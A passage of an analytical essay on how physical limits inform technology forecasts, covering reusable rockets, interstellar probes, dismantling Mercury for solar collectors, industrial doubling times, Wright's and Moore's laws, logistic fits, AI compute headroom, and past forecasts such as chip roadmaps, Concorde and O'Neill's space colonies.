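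The rest of the price pays for hardware, staff and profit. Falcon 9's first stage lands and flies again, but SpaceX loses the upper stage on every flight. Reflective Disequilibrium points out that aircraft and spacecraft cost similar amounts to build, and estimates that robust reuse could make launches about 100 times cheaper. As a rough check, fuel makes up a quarter to a third of airlines' costs, so the launch price might be $50 per kilogram if rockets were run as efficiently as airliners.

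Reusable rockets could thus cut the present launch price by a factor of about 80, to $50 per kilogram. That is still 50 times the dollar of electricity, and no chemical rocket is likely to close much of the gap. In the terms of the headroom argument, the energy limit is loose by a factor of 50. Even so, reaching $50 per kilogram would cut the cost of launching the million satellites that SpaceX has proposed, at about two tonnes each, from $8 trillion to $100 billion.

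### Travelling between stars

The fastest spacecraft so far is NASA's Parker Solar Probe, which reached 192 kilometres a second, or 0.06% of the speed of light, in December 2024. It got that speed by falling towards the Sun and would lose it on the way out. Voyager 1, the fastest craft leaving the solar system, moves at 17 kilometres a second. Light is 18,000 times as fast, and a trip to the nearest star at Voyager's speed would take 75,000 years.

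Engineers have studied much faster craft. Project Daedalus, a British design from the 1970s, would have used fusion to reach 12% of the speed of light and pass a nearby star without stopping. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, considered probes that do stop. A fixed launcher, such as a magnetic gun, would give each probe its speed, and the probe would carry only the fuel for braking. Close to the speed of light $c$, the rocket equation becomes

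$$\Delta v=c\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{v_e}{c}\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right)$$

They assumed that the payload, a machine able to build copies of itself, would weigh 30 grams.

| Braking fuel | Exhaust speed | Travel speed | Mass of probe at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 4% of light speed | 50% of light speed | 31 tonnes |
| Nuclear fusion | 8% | 80% | 14 tonnes |
| Antimatter | 57% | 99% | 3.2 kilograms |

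The results depend very strongly on the exhaust speed. A fission probe braking from 99% of light speed would have to weigh more than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that their least cautious assumption is probably that 90% of fission's energy can drive the rocket. If the engine were half as efficient, the probe's mass would rise from 31 tonnes to about 9,600 tonnes. The fission rocket needs exhaust 300 times as fast as that of the best ion engines flown so far, which expel propellant at around 40 kilometres a second.

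The launcher would be just as hard to build. A magnetic gun that accelerated a probe to half the speed of light at 1,000 times the Earth's gravity would have to be about as long as the distance from the Sun to Saturn. A laser or particle beam is more plausible because it could push the probe without a barrel.

The 30-gram payload is the assumption that matters most. With it, six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send fusion probes to every reachable galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg also consider a 500-tonne payload, based on a detailed 1980 design by Freitas, which would require 11,400 years of the Sun's output. Nobody has designed the 30-gram machine. Armstrong and Sandberg justify it by comparison with seeds, since a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree, but an acorn needs soil, water and air to do so.

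### Taking Mercury apart

The energy for such launches would come from a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg proposed making the collectors from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in iron. They start from two general premises, that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, and that machines can do any task that people can. Their plan then makes five specific assumptions:

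1. A third of the sunlight that hits a collector reaches Mercury as useful power.
2. The project begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet.
3. A tenth of the power lifts material into space, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram. Processing and waste use up the rest.
4. It takes five years to turn material into a collector and put it in orbit.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable.

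The new collectors send power back to Mercury, speeding up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling the planet would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the material removed in the last four years. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

The timetable is easy to reproduce. Sunlight at Mercury delivers about 9,160 watts per square metre, so each square metre of collector provides about 305 watts for lifting. That lifts enough material for another square metre in less than three days. But new collectors take five years to enter service, and in that time each existing square metre lifts enough material for about 680 more. Expanding from one square kilometre to the full sphere takes about six rounds of 680-fold growth, or roughly 30 years. Delays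 therefore matter more than efficiency. By this estimate, a tenfold drop in lifting efficiency would add about 16 years, while doubling the delay to ten years would add about 24.

The total energy is not an obstacle. Taking all of Mercury apart against its own gravity requires 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in about 80 minutes. A finished swarm would need about 40 hours, because only a thirtieth of the sunlight it collects goes into lifting material. The number of doublings is also small. Growing from one tonne to Mercury's mass takes 68 doublings, and the plan needs only about 55 because it starts with about 4,000 tonnes of panels and uses half of the planet.

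The plan looks weaker once heat is considered. To lift most of Mercury in four years at 10% efficiency, the machines would need more than 10²³ watts on average. If nearly all of the remaining 90% became heat on the planet, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 kelvin to radiate it away, more than twice as hot as the Sun's surface. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman instead asks how fast the work could go if the surface stayed cool enough for the machines. At 2,000 kelvin, around the melting point of Mercury's rock and iron, it would take about 850 years, even if only half of the power became heat.

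This objection rules out the 31-year timetable but not the swarm itself. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that most of each collector could be film a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A sphere of iron film that thin would need only about 0.2% of Mercury, and lifting that much at 2,000 kelvin would take less than three years. Struts and equipment would add to the mass, but the heat problem comes mainly from using the whole planet. Thequantummilkman also suggests mining asteroids, which are spread out and so lose heat more easily.

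A second gap in the plan is that it includes the collectors but not the mines, refineries and launchers. If the collectors multiply 680-fold every five years, the machines that make them must do the same, doubling about every six months. The energy calculation doesn't show that an industry can grow that fast.

### How fast industry can double

An industry's doubling time is how long it takes to double in size. The world economy grows about 3% a year, so it doubles in about 23 years. One reason it doesn't grow faster is that new factories need workers, which factories can't make.

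In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving asked how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work using today's production methods. American government tables record what each of 398 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it owns. Binder used these to calculate which mix of industries could copy itself fastest if it reinvested all its output. He included robots at $30,000 each and the computers to run them.

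If factories run around the clock except for maintenance, this economy doubles in 0.88 years. Costlier mining and energy, along with construction delays, raise that to 1.2 years. If people also consume a large share of the output, the doubling time rises to 2.2 years. Binder notes that a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Hadshar was also about a year.

The first doubling would be slower because industry would have to change what it makes. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output today but 17% in the fastest-growing economy described in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Binder expects the first doubling to take several years.

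Better technology could shorten these times. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* (2026), Binder designed a solar power system to copy itself as quickly as possible. Its panels are plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, and they need to last only a year. The system, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would take about ten days to produce the energy needed to build its replacement. Allowing for the factories and delays, it would double in about 16 days. The design still depends on unproven parts. For example, the catalyst in its batteries has to last a year but has so far lasted only hundreds of hours in tests.

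| System | Doubling time | Time for 55 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest algae | about 2 hours | 5 days |
| Solar power system designed to copy itself | 16 days | 2.4 years |
| The Mercury plan | about 6 months | about 30 years |
| Robot-run economy that reinvests everything | 1.2 years | 66 years |
| Robot-run economy that also supplies consumers | 2.2 years | 120 years |
| World economy at 3% growth | 23 years | 1,300 years |

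Algae show that solar-powered machinery can copy itself in hours, but only if all it has to make is more algae. As Binder points out, algae can't generate electricity, hold a large structure together or send energy over long distances. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) similarly criticises forecasters who cite the growth of fruit fly populations. The middle rows are more relevant. They suggest that the Mercury plan needs industry to grow two to four times as fast as present methods would allow even with free labour, and to do so on a planet with no existing suppliers.

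### Missing parts and scarce materials

An industry can double only if the supply of every part it needs doubles too. Binder's tables group products into broad industries and measure them in dollars, so a shortage of one component can go unnoticed. Denain and Rivière (2026) looked for such shortages in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*. They estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months, though from a tiny base. Output of robotic arms, a much more established product, was doubling only every eight years.

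The part in shortest supply was the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. If robot makers took the entire world supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Building a factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They leave out robots that build other robots, so their figures describe the start of such a boom better than its later speed.

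These shortages are temporary, because companies can build more reducer factories. Computer chips could hold growth back for longer. Binder concedes that chips, robots and vehicles have long supply chains that may limit growth more than energy does.

A factory on Mercury would need to make nearly everything itself. If its collectors used half of Mercury's mass, or 1.65 × 10²³ kilograms, importing just one billionth of that would mean shipping 1.65 × 10¹⁴ kilograms, nearly 90 years of the world's present steel output. A self-copying industry can rely on imported chips while it is small, but it would have to start making its own before it completed 55 doublings.

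Rare materials matter sooner on Earth. Binder's fast solar panels contain iodine and caesium, and known reserves of both would run out by the time the system supplied about 100 terawatts, five times present energy use. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though it costs more to extract, and panels without caesium may be possible. Binder estimates that using poorer ores of common metals would lower the growth rate by only about two percentage points, from nearly 80% a year. Oil is a bigger constraint, since building an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Switching to solar power and batteries at the costs expected in 2030 would lengthen the doubling time to about 1.5 years.

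### Keeping a swarm working

Machines also wear out. Replacing solar panels that last one year would use only about 3% of their output, if ten days of output really repays the energy used to make them. Collisions are a harder problem for a swarm of collectors around the Sun. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) explains that covering the Sun from every direction requires orbits at many angles. Collectors on crossing orbits pass each other at speeds comparable to their orbital speed, and only a limited number of belts fit without crossing.

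At Mercury's distance from the Sun, collectors would orbit at about 48 kilometres a second. A kilogram moving that fast carries as much energy as about 275 kilograms of TNT, so one collision could produce debris that destroys many more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg consider this manageable, because each collector would have ample power to adjust its course. That is reasonable while the control system works, but the swarm would need steering and repair for as long as it exists. A sparser swarm would be much safer, and one that caught only 1% of the Sun's light would still collect about 200 billion times as much energy as people use now.

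## Turning a gap into a dated forecast

A forecaster cannot tell how quickly a technology will improve from its distance to a physical limit alone. Chips of the present kind might become about 200 times as efficient, but that figure would be the same whether engineers needed 15 years or 1,500. To turn the gap into a dated forecast, most forecasters assume that past rates of progress will continue, that costs will fall as production grows, or that growth will follow an S-shaped curve that flattens near a ceiling.

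### Extending a trend

If performance doubles every $D$ years, closing a headroom of $H$ takes

$$t=D\log_2 H$$

years. One order of magnitude is about 3.3 doublings. Lloyd ended his paper on the ultimate laptop with a calculation of this kind. The laptop is about 40 orders of magnitude faster than a computer of 2000, and Moore's law would cover that distance in 250 years if it continued, which he thought "highly unlikely". His arithmetic is roughly right, since 40 orders of magnitude are 133 doublings, or 266 years at two years each.

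Because the time depends on the logarithm of the gap, even a large error in the limit changes the forecast only modestly. Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of ordinary matter is nearly eleven orders of magnitude lower, but using it only shortens the wait from 266 years to about 200. An error in the doubling time matters more. Increasing it from two years to three lengthens the wait from 266 years to 399.

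Even the past doubling time for the energy efficiency of AI chips is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives two years, and the group's 2026 page *AI energy use* repeats the 40% figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which covers a different set of chips, gives three years.

| Gap in energy efficiency | Doublings | Years, doubling every 2 years | Years, doubling every 3 years |
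|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (low estimate for CMOS) | 5.6 | 11 | 17 |
| 200 (central estimate for CMOS) | 7.6 | 15 | 23 |
| 1,000 (high estimate for CMOS) | 10.0 | 20 | 30 |
| 10^6.5 (Landauer limit, Davidson and colleagues) | 21.6 | 43 | 65 |

The 200-fold gap is measured from a 2023 chip, so chips would close it in about 2038 or 2046. The larger gap is measured from 2025 and would close in 2068 or 2090. Allowing 300 erasures per operation instead of ten reduces the larger gap to about 105,000-fold and the time needed to close it to 33 or 50 years.

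The dates for the larger gap also assume that another technology will take over without a pause when CMOS chips reach their own ceiling, after 15 to 23 years. This has happened before. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the long exponential trends in computing as a series of S-curves, one for each innovation. In memory, for example, Lloyd noted that the number of bits per unit of area had grown by a factor of 10⁸ in fifty years, to about one per square micrometre in 2000, and thought another fifty years of similar progress was conceivable. Kioxia's flash chip stores about 37,600 bits per square micrometre, 2.6 times as many as that pace required by 2026. The trend continued because manufacturers began stacking cells in layers when shrinking them became difficult.

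The trend also has to remain affordable. *The real cost of sequencing* cites Rock's law, under which the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. If a leading factory costs $20 billion, another 43 years of doubling would raise the price to about $35 trillion, nearly a third of what the world now produces in a year.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts usually miss. In the simplest version of their model, yearly growth varies randomly by a typical amount $K$ around a steady average. A forecaster who estimates the average from $m$ years of data and looks $\tau$ years ahead should expect an error of about

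$$K\sqrt{\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

in the logarithm of the result. The first term comes from future shocks, which partly cancel. The second comes from getting the average slightly wrong, and it dominates long forecasts because the same mistake repeats every year. For illustration, let $K$ be 0.15 and let the forecaster have 15 years of data. After 43 years, the typical error would be a factor of seven in efficiency, equivalent to about six years of progress. Choosing between the two doubling times in the table moves the date by 22 years, so the formula's error bars would make the forecast look much more certain than it is.

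### Using production instead of time

In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. This percentage is the learning rate. Wright's law says that the unit cost $C$ depends on total past production $X$ as

$$C=C_1X^{-b},\qquad \text{learning rate}=1-2^{-b}$$

where $C_1$ is the cost of the first unit. Small differences in the learning rate have large effects. To make something 200 times cheaper at a learning rate of 50%, an industry must increase its cumulative production 200-fold. At 20%, the increase has to be about 14 million-fold.

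Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested the law on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted six formulas to the data up to a given year, compared each formula's forecasts with what happened next, and repeated this for every possible starting year. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, closely followed by a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. A formula combining both laws matched past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues dropped it.

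The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a rate $g$ and cost falls at a rate $m$, then

$$X\propto e^{gt},\quad C\propto e^{-mt}\quad\Rightarrow\quad C\propto X^{-m/g}$$

which is Wright's law with $b=m/g$. Data of this kind can't show whether production or time causes the improvement. The difference matters when someone proposes to speed up production, because Wright's law then predicts faster progress and Moore's law does not.

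Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the exercise with 51 products and a method for estimating errors in advance. They also found little difference between the laws. They warn that causation can run backwards, since people buy more when prices fall, and cite research on fields where costs kept falling exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. Both points give a forecaster reason to be cautious about claims that doubling a factory's output will make the next improvement arrive sooner.

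Wright's law doesn't supply a date on its own either, because the forecaster still has to predict production. Errors also grow quickly as forecasts extend further ahead. Using data up to 2009 and the Moore's law formula, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The high end is 4 times the low end for 2020 and nearly 28 times for 2030. Their test also left out any product without ten unbroken years of data, so it provides little evidence about technologies that never reached the market.

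### Shulman's long extrapolation

In 2020, Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, applied Wright's law to a much longer period. He asked whether civilisation would eventually get close to physical limits or get stuck on a plateau, without the resources for its next breakthrough.

Shulman starts by observing that output has grown so fast that everything people have ever produced amounts to less than a century of production at the present rate. For AI chips, it amounts to only a few years. A civilisation that lasted a million years, about as long as a typical species of mammal, would produce more than 10,000 times total past output even if its annual output never grew. Solar power on Earth could support perhaps a thousand times the present scale of industry. Together, these would multiply cumulative output by about 10⁷, or 23 doublings.

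At a learning rate of 20%, 23 doublings make a product about 180 times cheaper. Shulman argues that gains of this size in rockets, robots and solar panels would be more than enough to start industry in space. The Sun's output would then allow industry to grow another billionfold, which would bring further learning. He concludes that technology would probably match or exceed the abilities of living things, such as how efficiently the brain computes and how quickly algae capture as much energy as it took to make them.

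The argument depends on economic growth to pay for the learning. At a 20% learning rate, each doubling of cumulative production needs twice as many units at 0.8 times the price, so it costs 1.6 times as much as the one before. The last of 23 doublings would cost tens of thousands of times as much as the first. Computing has been an exception. Its unit costs fell by nearly half with each doubling, so each doubling cost little more than the one before.

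The number of doublings left does not show how many years they will take. Suppose world output grows at 3% a year until it is a thousand times larger and then stops growing. That takes about 230 years and makes a typical product around nine times cheaper. To complete Shulman's calculation, cumulative output must then grow another 10,000-fold, which takes more than 300,000 years at constant output and makes the product another 19 times cheaper. Young industries can move much faster, because they start with little past production and can take a growing share of the economy. For the economy as a whole, though, Shulman's argument is much better evidence that technology will eventually improve enormously than that it will do so soon.

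Shulman himself called such extrapolations heroic. The longest series that Nagy and colleagues tested covered 39 years, and learning rates change, especially near physical limits. The argument does require learning to continue at some reasonable rate, in enough industries, for as long as civilisation lasts, but the rate doesn't have to stay exactly constant.

### Fitting an S-curve

Neither Moore's law nor Wright's law has a ceiling, so both eventually predict machines that physics forbids. The logistic curve is the usual remedy:

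$$\frac{dy}{dt}=ky\left(1-\frac{y}{L}\right),\qquad y=\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

Here $y$ is the present level, $L$ the ceiling, $k$ the early growth rate and $t_0$ the midpoint. While $y$ is small, the bracket is almost 1, so growth is nearly exponential. The curve is steepest when $y$ reaches half the ceiling, and then it flattens.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows why fitting this curve to past data usually fails to predict the ceiling. In one of its examples, the true curve has a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 1 and a midpoint at time 0, and the forecaster has only five measurements, from time −5 to −1. The table compares the true curve with three others, whose growth rates and midpoints make them match it exactly at times −2 and −1.

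| Time | Ceiling 1 (true) | Ceiling 2 | Ceiling 10 | Ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10 | 95 |

Up to time −1, the curves differ by at most 0.006. Sandberg and colleagues gave each measurement a typical error of 0.05, so a forecaster can't tell from the five points whether the ceiling is 1 or 100, even though the true curve has already covered more than a quarter of the distance to its ceiling.

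Over 500 runs of this fit, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, or 1.04 if the forecaster already knew the growth rate. Both averages are close to the true ceiling of 1, but this is weak evidence that the fit works, because the forecaster began by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely and so would have guessed 1 with no data at all. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) similarly finds that data from the early and middle parts of a logistic curve leave an extremely wide range of possible ceilings.

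Estimates of the ceiling also tend to be too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow. Sandberg and colleagues find that early estimates tend towards twice the present level, and suggest treating them as a lower bound. They give the example of oil, where forecasters have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world production but production has kept rising.

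A physical limit can help here, because it gives the forecaster a ceiling that doesn't come from the data. If the ceiling for CMOS chips is 200 times the efficiency of the 2023 chip and efficiency starts by doubling every two years, a logistic curve reaches half the ceiling in about 2038 and 90% of it in about 2045. The simple trend would have reached the full ceiling in 2038. But a loose limit would make this forecast far too optimistic, and even a tight one doesn't determine the shape of the curve. Sandberg and colleagues draw curves that are identical up to the midpoint and then approach the same ceiling at very different speeds.

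### The software gap in AI

Davidson and colleagues add several gaps together to estimate how far AI could progress. They measure this in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. They expect about 12 orders of magnitude from software, 6 from better chips and 5 from making more chips with energy collected on Earth, for a total of 23. Collecting the Sun's whole output would add 9 more, for a total of 32.

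Davidson and colleagues based the software figure on human learning, not on a law of physics. A person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. They assumed that training OpenAI's GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations, because they expected the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 to be as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If the model's operations were about as useful as the brain's, it would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, a gap of 5 orders of magnitude.

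They then add 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because human learning isn't at the limit either. People spend little of their lives studying and learn from poor material, and evolution had to fit the brain's methods to a living body. This brings the total to between 9 and 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

In December 2026, Our World in Data reported an estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for training GPT-6 Astra, which was released that September. This is the highest estimate for any model in its source database, and about a hundredth of the figure Davidson and colleagues assumed for GPT-6.

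The estimate fits what is known about the hardware. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying this was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips. If 100,000 chips like the B200 ran at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, they would take about four months to perform 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations and 35 years to perform 10²⁹.

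One reason for the shortfall is that a model's version number doesn't measure its training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, released GPT-5 without the larger training run that the pattern implied. Chips were also scarce. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that using 100 times the compute of GPT-4's initial training would take 800,000 H100 chips running for months, when OpenAI had about 500,000 chips in total and needed many of them to serve users.

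A training run of 10²⁹ operations may still come within a few years. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate such a run would come in the second half of 2029. The largest runs seem to have grown more slowly recently. xAI's Grok 4 set the previous record of about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in July 2025, and the record less than doubled in the next 14 months. At that pace, 10²⁹ would arrive around 2035. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, though, especially as Our World in Data has no figure for about half of the notable models, including many of the newest. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site to be capable of more than 225 runs the size of GPT-4's each month by the end of 2027, at which rate 10²⁹ operations would take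 almost two years.

Using GPT-6 Astra's figure reduces the first part of the software gap from 5 orders of magnitude to 3. The smaller gap is right only if the model is about as capable as an educated adult. If it is less capable, matching a person with present methods would take more computing, and the gap would be larger. The brain's computing power is even less certain. Joseph Carlsmith's range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the answer varies by four orders of magnitude depending on which value is used.

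| Brain's operations per second | Operations in 30 years | Gap from the assumed 10²⁹ | Gap from GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 7 orders of magnitude | 5 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 5 | 3 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 3 | 1 |

With the further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude included, the software gap could be anywhere from 5 to 15.

### The production gap

Davidson and colleagues use electricity supply to estimate how many more chips the world could run. Data centres used 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity in early 2025, and AI accounted for 10 to 20% of that, so AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the total. They suppose that this share could grow a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30%, then multiply by 3,000 for solar power on Earth. The result is a 300,000-fold increase, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which they round down to 5.

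The 3,000-fold increase is a loose limit. Using the 31-fold increase that ordinary panels on a tenth of the land would allow instead would shrink the production gap to 3.5 orders of magnitude. The hundredfold increase in AI's share also depends on how people choose to use electricity, which can't be derived from physics.

The starting point moves too. According to *AI energy use*, the power needed to train the leading models has been doubling every year. If AI's total electricity use had grown as fast since Davidson and colleagues published their estimate in March 2025, it would have more than tripled by December 2026, closing the gap by about half an order of magnitude.

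### Why the total is misleading

Effective compute is power $P$ times operations per joule $\eta$ times the gain from software $s$. Multiplying three separate limits gives the true limit only if a single system can reach all three at once. In general,

$$\max(P\,\eta\,s)\le \max P\times\max\eta\times\max s$$

There are good reasons to expect the left side to be smaller. Chips that waste little energy usually have to run slowly, so factories would have to make more of them to do the same work. The brain's efficient learning may also depend on its hardware, which stores memories where it computes. Software that copied the brain's methods might run badly on the chips that the efficiency figures are based on, which are designed for long, regular multiplications.

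The single figures also hide a very wide range.

| Source of improvement | Figure used by Davidson and colleagues | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 5 to 15 |
| Chips | 6 | 2.3 to 6.5 |
| Production on Earth | 5 | 3.5 to 5.5 |
| Total | 23 | 11 to 27 |

The three are unlikely to all lie at the same end of their ranges. If the errors are independent, the total is more likely to be between about 13 and 24, which puts 23 near the top. But the errors may not be independent. If the brain performs fewer operations than Davidson and colleagues assume, for example, the software gap is larger, but the brain is also weaker evidence that chips can become more efficient.

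Adding the gaps also hides how far apart in time the gains would come. A forecaster can date growth in production using the doubling times from the previous section. A robot-run economy that reinvested everything might double in 1.2 years, while the present world economy doubles in about 23.

| Improvement | Doublings | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, to the Landauer limit | 21.6 | 43 to 65 years |
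| Solar power on Earth, 3,000-fold | 11.6 | 14 to 270 years |
| The Sun's whole output, a billionfold more | 29.9 | 36 to 690 years |

The times in this table are correct only if growth continues at full speed until it hits the ceiling. On a logistic curve, the quantity would be only halfway to the ceiling by the date given, and would take another three doubling times to reach 90% of it. For the present world economy, that adds about 70 years for each of the two energy gaps.

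## Testing the method on past forecasts

People have been using physical limits to forecast technology for more than sixty years, and many of the outcomes are now known. Some forecasters thought a limit was closer than it was and announced the end of progress. Others saw that a limit was far away and expected technology to approach it, but the technology hardly improved.

### Limits that engineers passed

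In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead of Caltech calculated how small a transistor could get before its insulation broke down or current flowed through it uncontrolled. They concluded that transistors could become about a tenth as long as the smallest of the day, and that a chip could hold up to 100 million per square centimetre. Nvidia's B200 chip has about 13 billion per square centimetre, 130 times the calculated limit. Both kinds of failure depend on the voltage and the materials, which engineers later changed, along with the transistor's shape.

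The supposed limit on printing chips with a 193-nanometre laser failed for a similar reason. With light of wavelength $\lambda$, the lines printed in one exposure must be at least

$$d=\frac{\lambda}{2\,NA}$$

apart from centre to centre, where $NA$ measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. For the best lenses, $d$ is about 69 nanometres, and chipmakers have never beaten that in a single exposure. But they can print one set of lines and then a second set in the gaps, which halves the spacing. Each extra round adds cost and alignment errors, so the leading chipmakers eventually switched to light of 13.5 nanometres for their finest layers. The optics was right, but the forecast had assumed that each layer got only one exposure.

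The end of Moore's law is the most frequently announced limit. The National Research Council's *Implications of Emerging Micro- and Nanotechnologies* (2002) summarises the semiconductor industry's 2001 roadmap, which showed a "red-brick wall" in 2007, when chipmakers would need several improvements that nobody yet knew how to manufacture. The council saw no clear path beyond 2016. Intel got past the wall in 2007 by replacing the traditional insulator with one based on hafnium, and it introduced fin-shaped transistors a few years later. In 2016 it sold a server processor with 7.2 billion transistors, not far short of the 8.8 billion in the roadmap.

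The people who expected trouble were partly right. The roadmap projected that gates would shrink from 65 nanometres to 9 by 2016, but they are still about 14 nanometres long. Chipmakers kept increasing density mainly by fitting the rest of the transistor into less space. Constantin also reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, and Moore's original law was about the cheapest transistors.

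Constantin also cites a forecast by Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's present roadmap, that has yet to be tested. He expects printing with light to reach its limit around 2029. The earlier false alarms are a reason to doubt that transistor density will stop growing then, especially as chipmakers can stack transistors. But they are little evidence of whether the features will keep shrinking.

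### Gaps that stayed open

The same 2001 roadmap was badly wrong about speed. It projected that processors would go from 1.7 gigahertz in 2001 to 11.5 in 2010 and 28.8 in 2016, but ordinary processors in 2016 still ran at around 4 gigahertz. Markov recounts that Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling.

A short calculation with the roadmap's own figures shows the problem. The power a chip uses for switching is proportional to

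$$N\,C\,V^2 f$$

where $N$ is the number of transistors, $C$ the capacitance of each, $V$ the voltage and $f$ the clock speed. Between 2001 and 2016, $N$ was to rise 32-fold and $f$ 17-fold, while power rose only 2.2-fold. Capacitance shrinks roughly in line with size, which would have made it six or seven times smaller. If the same share of transistors switched in each cycle, the voltage would have had to fall about sixfold, from a little over 1 volt to about 0.2. Markov gives 0.2 volts as roughly the minimum, and circuits that close to it run slowly. In practice, voltages stopped falling at around 1 volt, because transistors designed for lower voltages leak too much when they are off.

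Transistors themselves could have run faster. Hobbyists have run an Intel processor at just over 9 gigahertz by cooling it with liquid helium. The roadmap is unusually good evidence because the same industry forecast both transistor count and clock speed at the same time, for the same chips. Its forecast of transistor count was within about a fifth of the Intel processor's actual count, but its forecast of clock speed was seven times too high.

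Airliners are further from any physical limit on speed than processors were in 2001. An aircraft could in principle approach orbital speed, about 28,000 kilometres an hour. Modern airliners cruise at about 900, slightly slower than the Boeing 707 of 1958. In the 1960s, America's aviation authority expected a market for 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003. The Soviet Union's Tu-144 carried passengers for seven months.

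Drag explains much of this. At twice the speed of sound, Concorde produced about 7 newtons of lift for each newton of drag, compared with about 18 for a jumbo jet, so it needed about 2.5 times as much thrust per tonne. It was also heavy for its roughly 100 seats, so it used several times as much fuel per passenger. Its sonic boom kept it from flying supersonically over most land, which ruled out many of the best routes.

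The widest gap is in space settlement. In a 1974 article in Physics Today, the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed building rotating cylinders for people to live in, mostly from lunar material. The earliest dates he gave were 1988 for the first, which would house 10,000 people, and 2008 for one that could hold millions. The strength of the walls limits how large such a cylinder can be. A cylinder of radius $R$ that spins fast enough to imitate the Earth's gravity puts a stress of $\rho gR$ on a wall of density $\rho$, so the largest possible radius equals the material's breaking length, which is 26 kilometres for strong steel wire. O'Neill's largest cylinder had a radius of 3.2 kilometres, about an eighth of that limit before counting the weight of soil and air.

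About ten people live in orbit today. O'Neill's plan depended on cheap launches, and NASA had forecast that the Space Shuttle would cost about $10 million a flight and fly around 50 times a year. The Shuttle cost about eight times as much to operate, after inflation, and never flew more than nine times in a year. O'Neill had also underestimated the mass. He estimated that a colony for 10,000 people would need half a million tonnes, but a 1975 NASA study found that it would need about 10 million, nearly all of it to block cosmic rays. The colony's estimated cost rose from about $31 billion to about $190 billion in a year.

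### Solar cells near their limit

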